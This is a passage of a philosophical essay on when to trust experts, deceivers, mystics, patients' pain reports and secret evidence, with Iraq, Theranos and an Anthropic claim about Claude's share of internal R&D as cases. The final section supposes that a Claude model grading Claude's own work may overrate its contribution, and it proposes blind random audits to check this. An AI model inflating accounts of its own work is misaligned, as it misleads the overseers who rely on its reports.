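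Levy finds the same problem with the other tests. When critics point to the financial interests of climate sceptics, the sceptics reply that climate scientists depend on grants. Both sides also have people with credentials. Frederick Seitz, a former president of the US National Academy of Sciences, supported campaigns that cast doubt on mainstream science, and opponents of COVID vaccines cite Robert Malone, who calls himself the inventor of mRNA technology. Track records help only if people can agree on what happened, and sometimes even specialists cannot. Levy cites studies that attribute many thousands of extra suicides and cancer deaths to the 2008 recession, and others that suggest total mortality tends to fall in a recession. When a record is easy to read, he adds, people have usually already read it and settled the dispute.

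Philosophers call it "epistemic trespassing" when an expert passes judgment on questions in another field, such as when a virologist declares that the benefits of a lockdown outweigh its economic costs. Most of them regard such judgments as unreliable. Levy argues that a novice who decides whether a scientific consensus arose properly is doing much the same thing with less training.

In his view, the tests extend trust a person already has. Someone who trusts the leading universities will trust people with degrees from them. A climate sceptic who trusts other institutions will trust the people those institutions endorse, and may check credentials and funding just as carefully. The tests therefore work well for people who already trust reliable institutions, but mislead others further.

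This is a strong argument against the idea that Goldman's tests could win over someone who trusts the wrong institutions, but a less convincing one that the tests give a novice no evidence of her own. Suppose that in a healthy field, a consensus forms behind 90% of true claims and 10% of false ones, while in a field ruled by groupthink it forms behind half of each. A novice who has no idea which kind of field she faces, and so gives each a probability of 50%, should expect a consensus behind 70% of true claims and 30% of false ones. The likelihood ratio is then about 2.3, compared with 9 in a healthy field, so the possibility of groupthink weakens the evidence a good deal but does not eliminate it. Levy could answer that she has no basis for the 50% either, and that someone who grew up among sceptics would put the probability of a healthy field much lower. That is true, but the consensus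 would still be some evidence unless the sceptic were certain of groupthink.

Levy also grants that the tests can guide simpler choices, such as which of two mechanics to use. For harder cases, he thinks improving the signs of expertise would be better than teaching novices to read them. When towns grew too large for buyers to know every seller, trade associations and government rules partly replaced personal reputation. He wants similar arrangements for information, so that sources that look reliable to the public are reliable more often.

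### Experts with a reason to mislead

Guerrero treats dishonesty as the central problem, while both sides of the debate so far have treated it as one among several. He thinks philosophers of testimony have spent too long on cases like asking a stranger for directions, where the speaker knows little more than the listener and has no reason to lie. Much of the testimony that matters comes from doctors, lawyers, mechanics, salespeople and politicians. They know far more about their subject than the listener, both parties are aware of this, and the expert may gain from a belief that does the listener no good. Guerrero calls such situations "strategic expertise contexts".

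He separates four questions a listener may need to answer: whether the speaker is an expert, whether she knows more than a rival, whether she sincerely believes what she says, and whether this statement is likely to be true. Diplomas mostly help answer the first two. An expert who wants to mislead is also harder to resist than an amateur, because listeners can't rely on their own sense of what is plausible.

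The usual remedy is to make experts disclose their interests, which Guerrero considers necessary but overrated. A patient already knows that surgeons earn money from operations, and this is true of every surgeon she could ask. He would record an expert's integrity as well as her successes, including whether she has faked data, quoted opponents out of context, refused to let other experts see her methods, or sold her opinion. Such records seldom exist in a form that the public can find and understand, so he proposes a public database of experts. A court or newspaper could draw experts from it at random, perhaps a hundred at a time, and see how their opinions divide. This would prevent a company from searching for the one scientist who agrees with it. Random selection would not help, however, if all the experts in the field had the same reason to mislead.

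Sometimes it is possible to change the expert's incentives. Guerrero tells the story of Chinese airline officials who had to make sure that their company's computers would keep working when the date changed to 2000, and who were on a plane at midnight. A passenger who knew nothing about software could see that they had a powerful reason to get it right. Such arrangements work only where everyone would notice a failure.

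### How a deceiver earns a good record

A good track record is reassuring partly because people assume that a liar would have slipped up somewhere. A liar who knows this has a reason to be truthful for a while. The economist Joel Sobel's *A Theory of Credibility* (1985) mathematically analyses how someone decides whether to trust a person whose motives are uncertain. Words alone can't establish those motives, so a person becomes credible by consistently giving accurate and valuable information. The paper also describes when it is advantageous to "cash in" on that reputation.

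An example with invented numbers shows how this can happen. A client consults an investment adviser once a year for three years. He may be a friend, who wants her to make money, or an enemy, who secretly bets an equal amount against her. She thinks there is an 80% chance that he is a friend. He knows whether each investment is good, but she does not. Each year she follows his advice and then sees how the investment turned out. If he has lied, she never consults him again. She will invest $1,000 in the first year, $5,000 in the second and $100,000 in the third, and each time she either doubles her money or loses it all.

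The enemy has to decide when to lie. The table gives his gains and losses in thousands of dollars.

| When he lies | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Year 1 | +1 | 0 | 0 | +1 |
| Year 2 | −1 | +5 | 0 | +4 |
| Year 3 | −1 | −5 | +100 | +94 |
| Never | −1 | −5 | −100 | −106 |

He does best if he invests $6,000 in telling the truth for two years and then lies in the third. He would lie sooner if he doubted that the client would come back. In the second year, a lie earns him $5,000 at once, while the truth costs him $5,000 and gives him a chance at $100,000. Waiting pays only if the chance that she returns is greater than 10%.

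The stakes also matter, because the enemy gains by waiting only if the client's investment jumps to $100,000. If she invested $5,000 every year, the cost of one year's honesty would cancel the profit from the next year's lie. He would therefore lie in the first year, and she would lose $5,000 and be rid of him.

The same reasoning explains why reputations often work. An adviser who cares only about money, and who profits when his clients do, may stay honest for decades because he wants them to return. Sobel sees this as a justification for long-term arrangements without binding contracts. But the adviser may lie if a single lie would earn him more than all the future business he would lose.

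By the third year, the client has seen two correct recommendations. Both a friend and an enemy waiting for the large investment would certainly have given them, so their likelihood ratio is 1 and she should still put the chance that her adviser is a friend at 80%. If half of all enemies were too impatient to wait and lied in the first year, a truthful first year would have a ratio of 2 and would raise her belief to 89%. A truthful second year would add nothing, because only patient enemies would be left. Even if she understands all this, she has reason to follow the advice in the third year, since an 80% chance of gaining $100,000 outweighs a 20% chance of losing it, but she will still lose the money if he is an enemy.

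### When a hundred correct checks show nothing

The adviser in the example cannot profit from his reputation without losing it, because the client always discovers the lie. But if nobody will ever check some of a source's claims, he can lie in only those claims and keep his reputation forever.

Suppose a listener thinks there is an 80% chance that a source is honest and a 20% chance that he is a careful deceiver, who lies only where she can't check. She checks a hundred of his claims, and all of them are true. If we assume for simplicity that he makes no innocent mistakes, an honest source and a careful deceiver would both be certain to pass every check. The likelihood ratio is therefore 1, so her odds that he is honest stay at 4 to 1, or 80%. A thousand more checks of the same kind would not change this.

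The hundred checks do rule out other kinds of bad source. A careless source who gets one claim in ten wrong, whether or not anyone is checking, would pass them all less than once in 37,000 attempts. A liar who lies 5% of the time without noticing which claims can be checked would pass about once in 170. So a clean record is strong evidence of competence, but it is evidence of honesty only to the extent that a dishonest source would have had trouble keeping it clean.

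This limits what Goldman's best test can show. A correctly predicted eclipse or a successful repair shows that the expert knows her subject. If she has no motive to deceive, her claims that people will never be able to check are probably just as good. But if she has such a motive and can foresee which claims people will be able to check, her successes with those claims don't show that she is honest about the rest.

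### Checking claims that the source thought were safe

The deceiver's method depends on knowing in advance which claims will be checked. A listener can prevent this by choosing claims at random after the source has made them, including some the source thought nobody would examine. Such checks may be too demanding to carry out often, but they needn't be frequent to be useful.

Suppose a deceiver tells 20 lies, and the listener has a 5% chance of checking each one. If the checks are independent, the probability that the listener checks none of the lies is 0.95²⁰, or about 36%. The listener therefore has about a 64% chance of catching at least one.

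If a few surprise checks find nothing, that is evidence of the source's honesty, which even a hundred predictable checks could not provide. An honest source would always pass, while the deceiver would pass 36% of the time, so the likelihood ratio is about 2.8. A listener who was 80% confident that the source was honest should now be about 92% confident.

In the patient's case, a hospital could pick a random 5% of the surgeon's past recommendations and give the traces to outside cardiologists without telling them what he had advised. If he had recommended operations his patients did not need, the reviewers would probably disagree with him unusually often. One disagreement would not prove he had lied, since competent doctors differ over difficult traces. The reviewers would also have to be independent, because colleagues who earn their living from the same operation might approve of everything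 he did.

The chance of finding a lie depends on how the lies are spread across the files. If all 20 are in one file, and the auditor opens 5% of the files, she has only a 5% chance of finding any of them. Random checks are also weak against someone who plans to lie only once. They would miss that lie 95% of the time, so a clean result would raise the listener's belief in his honesty from 80% to just 81%. The threat of a check won't always deter him either. With a 5% chance of exposure, he gains on average by lying unless he would lose at least 20 times as much from exposure as he gains from the lie. The listener needs to check a much larger share of very important claims, or all of them.

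Checking a random sample of a source's claims does not always work. A report of pain or a ten-year forecast is no easier to verify today if it is chosen at random. A source that keeps its evidence secret may let inspectors in, but if it also decides which documents they see, it can still hide its lies. On a cognitive island, an auditor could choose a moral adviser's recommendations at random, but she would have to judge them by her own moral views, and someone with different views could reject her verdict.

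## Can a private experience give its owner authority over others?

Nobody can review another person's vision the way an outside doctor can review a surgeon's files. George Fox, who founded the Quakers in seventeenth-century England, was walking with friends when he saw three church spires. His friends told him the place was Lichfield, and he felt God command him to go there. Although it was winter, he left his shoes with some shepherds. He walked up and down the streets crying "Wo to the bloody city of Lichfield!", and the marketplace looked to him like a pool of blood.

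The American psychologist and philosopher William James collected many such reports, and he quotes Fox's own account of that day in *The Varieties of Religious Experience* (1902). In *Lectures XVI and XVII*, on mysticism, he asks whether these reports give anyone a reason to believe. He calls a state mystical if the person can't put its content into words but takes it to be knowledge.

James first concludes that well-developed mystical states usually are "absolutely authoritative" for the people who have them, and have a right to be. People trust their senses because the senses seem to bring them face to face with facts, and a mystic's experience does the same for him. James adds a practical argument that if a man finds he can live by his vision, the majority has no business ordering him to live differently, and locking him up would only make him more stubborn.

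Outsiders, however, have no duty to accept a mystic's revelations uncritically. James argues that most of the agreement mystics could cite as evidence disappears on a closer look. In Indian philosophy, the Sankhya school is dualist, while Vedanta holds that everything is one. The great Spanish mystics experienced union with God as something like an occasional miracle, rather than a oneness that had always existed. The classic tradition is also a selection, because religious schools preserved the kinds of mysticism that suited them. Textbooks on insanity describe patients with the same voices, missions and sense of hidden meaning, but in dreadful forms. James therefore wants outsiders to test mystical claims against the rest of experience.

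James's third conclusion is that, because of mystical states, ordinary consciousness can no longer claim to be the only judge of what people may believe. These states usually add a meaning to the facts without contradicting anything the senses report, so ordinary observation can't refute them. They might reveal a wider world, and James calls what they offer "hypotheses". This result is modest, because the fact that a hypothesis hasn't been refuted is no reason to believe it if no observation could count against it.

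### How does the mystic know?

James's own examples cast doubt on his first conclusion. He reports that people who inhale nitrous oxide seem to see "depth beyond depth of truth". Any words they remember afterwards turn out to be nonsense, but the sense of a profound meaning remains. The writer J. A. Symonds felt God's presence under chloroform and woke screaming at the loss of it. He decided that his excited brain had tricked him, then wondered whether the experience had been real. If the feeling of insight can come without any insight, even the person who has it needs to ask where the feeling came from.

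Locke had pressed this question two centuries earlier in *An Essay Concerning Human Understanding*. Boespflug and Pasnau note in *Locke on Enthusiasm* that he added the chapter on enthusiasm to the fourth edition, of 1700. By "enthusiasm" Locke meant mistaking the products of one's own overheated brain for messages from God. He grants that nobody can deny a man feels what he says he feels, but asks whether the man perceives an inclination to act or "the Spirit of God moving that inclination". Fox could hardly be wrong that he felt the command "like a fire" in him, but he could be wrong that it came from God.

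Enthusiasts, who claimed direct revelation from God, answered that the inner light was too bright to doubt. To Locke, this meant only that "they are sure, because they are sure". Zealots on opposite sides feel equally sure, and St Paul believed he had a call from God when he was persecuting Christians. If false revelations feel as certain as true ones, the feeling of certainty has a likelihood ratio of 1, so it is not evidence that a revelation is true, even for the person who has it.

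Locke accepted revelation, and he pointed out that the prophets had wanted outward signs too. Moses saw a bush burn without being consumed, but he did not think this enough until God turned his rod into a serpent. Without a sign, Locke would still accept a message that agreed with reason or Scripture, since believing it carried no risk. But such a message adds little, because reason or Scripture already supports the belief.

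Fox later wondered why God had sent him to Lichfield. He considered the blood shed there in the civil war, but other towns had suffered as much. He came to believe that a thousand Christians had died there under the Roman emperor Diocletian. This was not the kind of sign Locke had in mind, because Fox found it only after the vision, and an old town is likely to have some bloodshed in its past that would fit.

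### Revelation at second hand

A sign may convince the prophet who receives it, but other people only hear about it. Thomas Paine, in *Age of Reason* (1794), wrote that a revelation is "revelation to the first person only, and hearsay to every other". Paine believed in God and did not deny that God could speak to people. But he argued that the Israelites had only Moses's word that the commandments came from God, and that he himself had only a historian's word that Moses had said so. He also argued that the commandments themselves were not evidence of a divine origin, since any competent lawgiver might have written them.

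Paine also considered what evidence a claim would have left if it were true. Nobody could have witnessed a virgin conception, so those who told the story ran no risk of exposure. Jesus's ascension could have been visible to all Jerusalem, like a balloon flight, but only eight or nine people are supposed to have seen it. Paine thought that if everyone is required to believe a claim, the evidence for it should be open to all.

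Hearsay in Paine's sense can still be valuable, since it includes most knowledge of history. But a prophet's honesty gives listeners little reason to believe his claim, even though honesty does much to support ordinary testimony. Suppose God speaks to one man, while a fever gives another man an experience that feels exactly the same. Both honestly report that God spoke to them. A listener who is certain that both men are honest still can't tell which one God spoke to.

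### Can anyone prove that the senses are reliable?

Sanderson, in *William James on Mystical Experience*, gives a common objection to James's comparison of mystical experience with the senses. If a woman says she saw a plane, other people who were looking at the sky can say whether they saw it too, but they can't observe her experience of God.

The philosopher William Alston replied that the reliability of the senses is harder to prove than this objection assumes. He debated the question with Evan Fales in Peterson and VanArragon's *Contemporary Debates in Philosophy of Religion* (2020). In Alston's example, people have learned that milk sours more slowly when cold, so they predict that it will last longer in the refrigerator, and they turn out to be right. Such successes seem to show that the senses are reliable, but people know about the successes only from looking at, smelling or tasting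 the milk, so any such proof relies on the senses it is supposed to support.

Alston argues that people may accept what an experience seems to show until they find a reason not to, because they have to start by trusting some kind of experience. A man who thinks he sees an elephant in his garden has reason to doubt it if there are no elephants in the area or if his eyesight is bad. In *Precis of Perceiving God* (1994), Alston accuses his critics of a "double standard" when they require mystics to give a proof that nobody can give for the senses. He also thinks it unfair to demand the same sort of checks for mystical experience as for sense perception. Physical objects behave regularly, so observers can test one another's reports, but God need not appear to everyone who looks in the right direction.

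Fales asks mystics to rule out other causes of their experiences, as people do with sight, but not to refute someone who doubts everything. He gives the example of finding a skinned cat on his lawn. The cat could have been skinned in several ways, so he looks for a bloody knife, tests the blood and questions witnesses to learn what happened. Any experience could likewise have several causes, and only further checks can narrow them down. People make such checks even when they look at a refrigerator, but they rarely notice because they have learned to make them automatically.

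Alston is right that no one can justify the senses without relying on them, but the checks people make with their senses, though circular, could have failed. The cold milk might have soured first, or someone might have touched the refrigerator and found that it was a painting. The tests that Alston finds in contemplative communities are much weaker. One is whether an experience agrees with the community's doctrine, which can't show that the doctrine is true. Another is whether the experience brings lasting peace and spiritual growth, but a comforting mistake might do that too. The best test is whether the experience contains something the person would not have thought of alone, though it is hard to know what a person might have thought of.

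Fales also cites evidence that mild seizures in the brain's temporal lobes can produce powerful mystical experiences. Alston replies that brain activity also directly causes sight, yet nobody concludes that trees are unreal, and that God could be an earlier cause of the experience. That is possible, but if a seizure would produce the same experience whether or not God caused the seizure, the experience is no evidence that he did.

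Alston thinks the most serious problem for his view is that different religions produce contradictory beliefs in the same way. He concludes that people can rationally continue the practice they already follow and hope that the contradictions will eventually be resolved. His argument allows a Christian to remain a Christian, but it gives an outsider no reason to prefer the Christian's reports to a Hindu's. So even if Alston's argument succeeds, it does not refute James's second conclusion.

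### Following the training

A defender of contemplation could tell the outsider to try it instead of arguing, because if she meditates for long enough under a good teacher, she will see for herself. It is no objection that few people have done this. The heart patient can't read her own trace either, but she could learn to at medical school. As Alston says, nobody thinks less of Einstein's insights because they came to so few people.

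The value of the trainees' agreement depends partly on whether they are independent witnesses. They read the same books, do the same exercises and hear from the same teachers what they should expect, much as the observers of N-rays knew when a spark was supposed to brighten. The doctrinal test weakens the evidence further. Suppose 100 trainees have a powerful experience and 40 of the experiences fit the doctrine. If the teachers tell the other 60 trainees that they were deluded, all the approved reports will agree with the doctrine, whether or not it is true.

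Agreement between traditions that had little contact would be better evidence. James found some, but it was about a feeling of enlargement, union and release, which he says has "no specific intellectual content whatever of its own". People trained in different traditions therefore tend to agree about the feeling, while those who agree about God or the self mostly share teachers.

If someone meditates for ten years and sees nothing, her teacher can say that she was not humble or receptive enough. Alston admits that there is no reliable test for humility or a loving attitude to God, and that no list of conditions would guarantee an experience of him, so a failure never clearly counts against the claim. Some people may lack the capacity, as James suggests when he says that it takes a musical ear to know the value of a symphony. But anyone can test a musical ear by playing two notes and asking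 which is higher, and a medical school can test its students on traces from patients whose later history it knows.

Failures can also go uncounted without anyone explaining them away. If 1,000 people start the training and 950 leave because nothing happens, all 50 who finish may say that it works. To find out how often it works, someone would have to record everyone who started and later ask them all what they experienced.

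Such a study could show that the training produces the experience, and a teacher who had predicted this would deserve credit. But the study would not show that the experience reveals anything beyond itself, since nitrous oxide also gives many people a sense of profound truth.

### Why people believe reports of pain

Alston compares mystical experience with introspection, a person's awareness of her own mind. People usually believe a man who says he feels excited, even if others in the same situation don't. They also believe the heart patient when she says her chest hurts. It may seem inconsistent to accept her word but reject the mystic's, since neither can show the experience to anyone.

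The patient, however, makes a much smaller claim. Pain is common, and believing a report of it doesn't require anyone to change their view of the world. She is also unusually well placed to know, because someone who seems to herself to be in severe pain is in pain, whereas someone who thinks she sees a cow may be looking at a car. The patient might lie or choose the wrong word, but she can hardly make the honest mistake that Locke feared in enthusiasts.

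Suppose, for illustration, that 95% of people in severe pain say so when asked, and that 5% of people who aren't in pain pretend to be. A report of pain then has a likelihood ratio of 19. Now suppose that 95% of people to whom God has spoken say so, and that 95% of people who have had the same experience from another cause also say that God has spoken to them. All of them are honest, but their reports have a likelihood ratio of 1, so they are no evidence of what caused the experience.

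Behaviour and circumstances also offer partial checks on reports of pain. A person in pain may limp, sleep badly or give up activities she loves, and a broken bone makes her report more likely to be true. *Thwarted credibility work and double binds in medically unexplained pain in Japan*, a qualitative study, describes how people whose pain had no known cause tried to show doctors its effects on their daily lives and brought images and statements from their families as evidence. Doctors still often treated negative test results as a reason to dismiss the patients.

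A negative test result should usually change a doctor's mind very little about whether a patient's pain is real. Suppose a scan finds a cause in 30% of patients with real pain and an apparent cause in 10% of people who are pretending. It will be negative for 70% of the first group and 90% of the second, a likelihood ratio of about 0.78. A doctor who was 90% sure that the pain was real should still be about 88% sure after a negative scan.

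The doctor also has to decide whether to treat the patient. As *Inaudible and invisible* points out, "I am in pain" is a request for acknowledgement and care as well as a claim. If leaving real pain untreated is ten times as bad as giving a painkiller to someone who is pretending, the doctor should give it whenever the chance of real pain is above one in eleven. She can therefore have good reason to treat a patient whose report she doubts. A riskier drug would require stronger evidence.

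### When a listener refuses to believe

The philosopher Miranda Fricker calls it *testimonial injustice* when a listener gives a speaker less credibility than she deserves because of a prejudice about the kind of person she is. *Fundamental issues in epistemic injustice in healthcare* notes that on Fricker's account the prejudice must be unintentional. A doctor who deliberately sets aside an irrelevant detail does not do the patient this kind of injustice.

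*Time to Analgesia Provision for Abdominal Pain Presentations in the Emergency Department* reviewed the past treatment of men and women who came to hospital with abdominal pain. The women waited a median of 16 minutes longer for their first painkiller. Pain scores, staff ratings of urgency and final diagnoses differed little between the sexes. Men were also more likely to receive a painkiller by a route other than the mouth or gut, such as injection, and 133 of the 154 doses given this way were opioids.

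Delayed or weaker pain treatment does not prove that clinicians disbelieve a patient. *The gender pain gap in prehospital analgesia*, an analysis of 106,888 helicopter rescue missions, found that women received fewer and weaker painkillers than men despite similar pain assessments. It lists prejudice as one possible cause, but another is that clinicians overestimate the risk of side effects in women. Experiments can separate these explanations better because they can vary only the patient's sex and ask participants directly how much pain the patient has. *Medical student perceptions of gender and pain*, a review of nine studies, found two in which students gave women lower pain ratings than men in otherwise identical cases. Students judging simulated patients may not behave like doctors in a busy hospital, but fear of side effects less easily explains these lower ratings.

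Disbelief can also deprive doctors of information. *Painful subjects* is a study of people with Ehlers-Danlos syndromes, which are inherited disorders of connective tissue. Some participants had faced so much doubt that they stopped mentioning their pain, although they knew doctors needed to hear about it. Some came to believe they lacked the authority to interpret their own experiences. A patient quoted in *Reflections on Epistemic Injustice to Advance Person-Centred Care* described a doctor who, "if she couldn't find a cause, assumed it was nothing". If patients learn to keep quiet with such a doctor, she will hear about fewer unexplained pains and may conclude that they are rare.

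Fricker's idea also helps distinguish fair doubts about a mystic from unfair ones. The magistrates of Lichfield would have wronged Fox if they had refused, because he was a Quaker, to believe that he felt anything unusual. But it would have been fair to doubt that God had sent him if they would also have doubted a bishop who told the same story.

### Authority about the experience and about the world

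*Fundamental issues in epistemic injustice in healthcare* quotes a doctor whose patients tell him things like "when I eat lettuce my elbow hurts". A patient who says this has authority about the pain in her elbow, and the doctor would need a strong reason to doubt that she feels it, but she has no such authority about whether lettuce causes it. To find out, she would have to eat lettuce on some days and not on others, ideally without knowing which, and record when her elbow hurt. Similarly, someone who has lost a hand may feel real pain in it, but that pain is not evidence that the hand is still there.

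People have authority about their experiences because they are the ones who have them, but they don't have the same authority about what those experiences seem to show about the world, because something else might have caused them. James could therefore have said that a mystical state settles for the mystic what he felt, but leaves its cause open for him and everyone else. Fox could insist that he had felt the fire and had the vision of blood, but his claim that God had sent them needed further evidence.

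A private experience can sometimes give its owner authority about the world. If a man says that his knee aches before rain, his neighbours can't feel the ache, but they can record his reports and check the next day's weather. If his knee aches before 60% of wet days and 20% of dry ones, an ache has a likelihood ratio of 3. Where it rains one day in four, an ache raises the chance of rain from 25% to 50%, so a neighbour who has never felt such an ache can sensibly take an umbrella. Fales argues that prophecies are the only mystical claims that people can check in a comparable way, and that these prophecies almost always fail. Fox's message gave the people of Lichfield no prediction to check the next day.

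## How much weight should evidence kept secret receive?

George Fox could not show anyone his vision, so nobody could fairly hold that against him. A source that keeps evidence secret chooses not to show it. A government that claims to know of a hidden weapons programme has recordings and photographs it could publish, and a company that claims to have invented a better blood test has a machine it could show. A listener who never sees this evidence can still consider what to infer from the refusal.

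### Why silence can count against a source

In 1981 the economists Sanford Grossman, in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, and Paul Milgrom, in *Good News and Bad News*, separately considered a seller who knows how good his product is and can prove it free of charge. The seller can keep quiet but can't fake the proof. Both concluded that buyers should assume the worst about the product if the seller says nothing.

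Suppose the quality of each source's evidence is a number from 0 (worthless) to 100 (conclusive), and every value is equally likely. If no source shows its evidence, listeners will assume the average, 50. A source whose evidence is worth 80 is then underrated, so it shows the evidence, and so does every other source above 50. The sources still withholding evidence are between 0 and 50, with an average of 25. Now a source at 40 does better by showing its evidence, and once every source above 25 has done so, the average for the rest falls to 12.5. The average keeps halving towards 0, until every source has a reason to show its evidence except one whose evidence is worthless.

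Silence counts against a source only if listeners know that the source has evidence and think through why it is silent, and often they don't. Jin, Luca and Martin (2021), in *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, had people play a disclosure game and found that receivers were not suspicious enough of silent senders, so senders with poor numbers gained by hiding them.

### When a source is not free to speak

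Ronald Dye's *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information* (1985) showed that the argument fails when investors can't be sure that a silent manager has anything to disclose. A duty of secrecy has the same effect, because a source bound by it stays silent however good its evidence is.

Take 100 sources and suppose that the law forbids 50 of them to disclose. Their evidence averages 50. Call the value that listeners give to silence *t*. The other 50 sources will speak if their evidence is worth more than *t* and keep quiet if it is worth less. About *t*/2 of them keep quiet, and their evidence averages *t*/2. The value of silence has to equal the average of everyone who is silent:

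t = (50 × 50 + t/2 × t/2) / (50 + t/2)

The solution is about 41. Of the 71 silent sources, 50 have no choice and 21 are hiding weak evidence, but the listener can't tell which is which. The value of silence rises quickly with the share of sources under a duty:

| Share of sources forbidden to disclose | Value of silence |
|---|---|
| None | 0 |
| 1% | 9 |
| 10% | 24 |
| 50% | 41 |
| 90% | 49 |
| All | 50 |

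So a real duty of secrecy largely excuses silence, but it never raises the value above 50. A minister who says "if you had seen what I have seen, you would agree" may be telling the truth, but the listener should still treat the hidden evidence as average at best. The excuse also holds only if the duty covers good and bad evidence alike. If the minister can lift the secrecy whenever the evidence helps him, his silence should count against him, as it does for Grossman's seller.

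A source can reveal a trade secret, but doing so is costly. Robert Verrecchia (1983) analysed such costs in *Discretionary Disclosure*. Suppose sources' quality scores are spread evenly from 0 to 100. If showing evidence costs a source the equivalent of 10 points, all sources above 20 will still show it, and those that stay silent will average 10. If it costs 30 points, only sources above 60 will show it, and those that stay silent will average 30. A listener should therefore ask how much it would cost the source to show the evidence in question.

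### Iraq's weapons

On 5 February 2003 the US Secretary of State, Colin Powell, told the United Nations Security Council that Iraq was hiding chemical and biological weapons and still trying to build nuclear ones. He played intercepted conversations and showed satellite photographs, but the US government kept most of its evidence secret. It did have informants to protect, but it had just shown that it could release intelligence when that helped its case, so listeners could not assume that it was withholding the rest to keep informants safe.

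Some of the intelligence the US government withheld before the Iraq war would have weakened its case against Iraq. The Senate's intelligence committee found in 2004 that the public version of an October 2002 assessment had dropped caveats from the classified version, and so misrepresented the agencies' judgments. The public version mentioned that some specialists thought Iraq's aluminium tubes were for conventional weapons rather than for enriching uranium, but not that these specialists included the Energy Department's experts, who knew most about the subject.

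The agencies had also fooled themselves. A presidential commission led by Laurence Silberman and Charles Robb concluded in 2005 that they had been "dead wrong" in almost all their judgments about Iraq's weapons, but it found no evidence that political pressure had caused the errors. Powell had cited four informants on mobile biological laboratories. The main one, a defector in Germany code-named Curveball, had told a false story, and American intelligence officers had not been able to question him directly. The Defense Intelligence Agency had declared another of the four a fabricator in May 2002, but the warning did not reach the people who prepared the speech. The four accounts sounded like independent confirmation, and the Council had no way to find out how little they provided.

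Grossman and Milgrom assume that a source knows how good its evidence is. When it doesn't, secrecy does a different harm by keeping out people who could correct its mistakes. The United States had also accused Iraq of seeking uranium in Niger. It gave the supporting documents to the International Atomic Energy Agency in February 2003, and on 7 March the agency's director told the Security Council that they were not authentic.

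Many governments took Saddam Hussein's failure to account for his old weapons as a sign that he still had them. The Iraq Survey Group, which searched the country after the invasion, reported in 2004 that he had no stockpiles but had wanted Iran to believe he might. Proof that he had disarmed would have helped him with those governments but hurt him with Iran, so anyone who considered only the governments would misread his silence.

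### Theranos

The American company Theranos claimed that its device could run a wide range of tests on a few drops of blood from a finger. When people asked how the device worked, the company cited trade secrets. In February 2015 the medical researcher John Ioannidis pointed out in *Stealth Research* that the medical journals contained almost nothing about the technology, although investors valued the company at $9 billion.

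Protecting trade secrets was a reasonable excuse for Theranos not to explain the chemistry of its blood-testing device, but a weak one for avoiding outside tests. The company could have taken blood from the same patients for its device and for a hospital laboratory, then published both sets of results without letting anyone open the device. A company with a working device would have lost little and gained a great deal by doing this, so the evidence Theranos kept secret deserved almost no weight.

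In 2015 a team from the Icahn School of Medicine at Mount Sinai compared Theranos with two large laboratory companies, without Theranos's help, by sending 60 healthy adults to buy tests from all three. Theranos marked results as abnormal about 1.6 times as often as the others. The US Securities and Exchange Commission alleged in 2018 that Theranos's device could do only a small number of tests and that the company ran most patients' tests on other manufacturers' machines. In 2022 a jury convicted Theranos's founder, Elizabeth Holmes, of defrauding investors.

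### A figure from inside an AI company

AI developers often make claims about unreleased models and internal work that outsiders can't inspect. In September 2026, Anthropic announced that its Claude model "leads" 26% of the company's AI research and development, up from less than 1% in February. Business Today explains in *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* that "leads" means Claude can complete most of a task from a general instruction while people supervise. This is the second-highest of six levels. Claude had not reached the highest, full autonomy, in any area Anthropic measured.

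According to IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), Anthropic collected about 15,000 tasks from its July 2026 work records, Slack messages and other documents, and sorted them into a hierarchy of 542 categories. Claude then investigated how people and AI did the work, and a separate Claude model graded the level of automation. Because both are Claude models, they may share any tendency to overrate Claude's contribution. Anthropic acknowledges the risk of using AI to assess AI-generated work.

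It is also hard to guess which way the company's interests would push the figure. A high number would impress investors and support chief executive Dario Amodei's call for slower development, while a low one would reassure people who fear that AI is escaping human control.

An outside group could check the figure by drawing 400 of the 15,000 tasks at random, reading the original records and grading them without seeing Claude's grades. If all tasks count equally and the true share is 26%, the group's result would fall within about four percentage points of that figure 95% of the time. The graders would need a precise rule for what counts as leading, and they should include some tasks that people are known to have done alone, to learn how often the Claude grader reports leadership where there was none. To confirm the rise since February, they would have to grade February's work by the same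 rule. They would also need to draw the tasks from the complete archive, not from records Anthropic had selected.

Other figures depend less on judgment. Anthropic estimated that in one week of July about 6% of the computing power it used for AI research and development went to safety work. *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development* (Wheatley, 2026) quotes the company's view that computing power is "among the most verifiable inputs" to AI research. Machines log what they run, though someone still has to decide which work counts as safety.

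Outsiders can sometimes check a company's reasoning even when they can't see its data. In April 2026 Anthropic claimed that a model called Mythos had made its employees much more productive, and estimated that the gain would have to be about ten times larger to double the overall pace of progress. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* argued that speeding up the staff's work about fivefold would be enough. That figure was a guess too, but the dispute shows why it is worth publishing an argument along with its conclusion, since Redwood would have had nothing to criticise if Anthropic had announced only that its models were not dangerously speeding up research.

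### The developers' reasons for secrecy

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that some safety-relevant information could help malicious actors and some is commercially sensitive, such as details of computing power and training. These are serious reasons for secrecy. A description of how a model gets past security systems could serve as instructions for an attacker. If a rival copied a training method, the whole industry could speed up, so someone who fears rapid progress might want the method kept secret even if they don't care about Anthropic's profits.

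Some reasons for secrecy excuse silence better than others. A company has to protect its customers' data whether the data make it look good or bad, and that kind of duty makes silence worth about 41 or more. Disclosing training details is closer to incurring Verrecchia's costs, which a developer may accept when the evidence is flattering. Listeners can tell these two kinds of silence apart more easily if the company decides what kinds of information to keep secret before anyone knows what the evidence will show.

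### An inspector who reports a verdict

If the public can't see the evidence, an inspector can look at it and report whether it supports the claim. Anthropic compares this with banking, where regulators station examiners inside the largest banks (Infobae, *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado*, 2026). The public then no longer has to rely on the company's account of its own evidence, but it does have to trust that the inspector is competent, has no reason to please the company, saw the evidence that mattered and was free to report it.

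Inspectors who are given access to a site can still miss important evidence, as happened at Theranos. *Bad Blood* (2018), by John Carreyrou, the journalist who exposed the company, relates that a state inspector visited its laboratory in 2013 and saw only the floor with ordinary commercial machines. Staff had been told not to use the door to the room with the company's own devices during her visit. Federal inspectors came in 2015, after a former employee complained, and found problems that put patients in immediate jeopardy.

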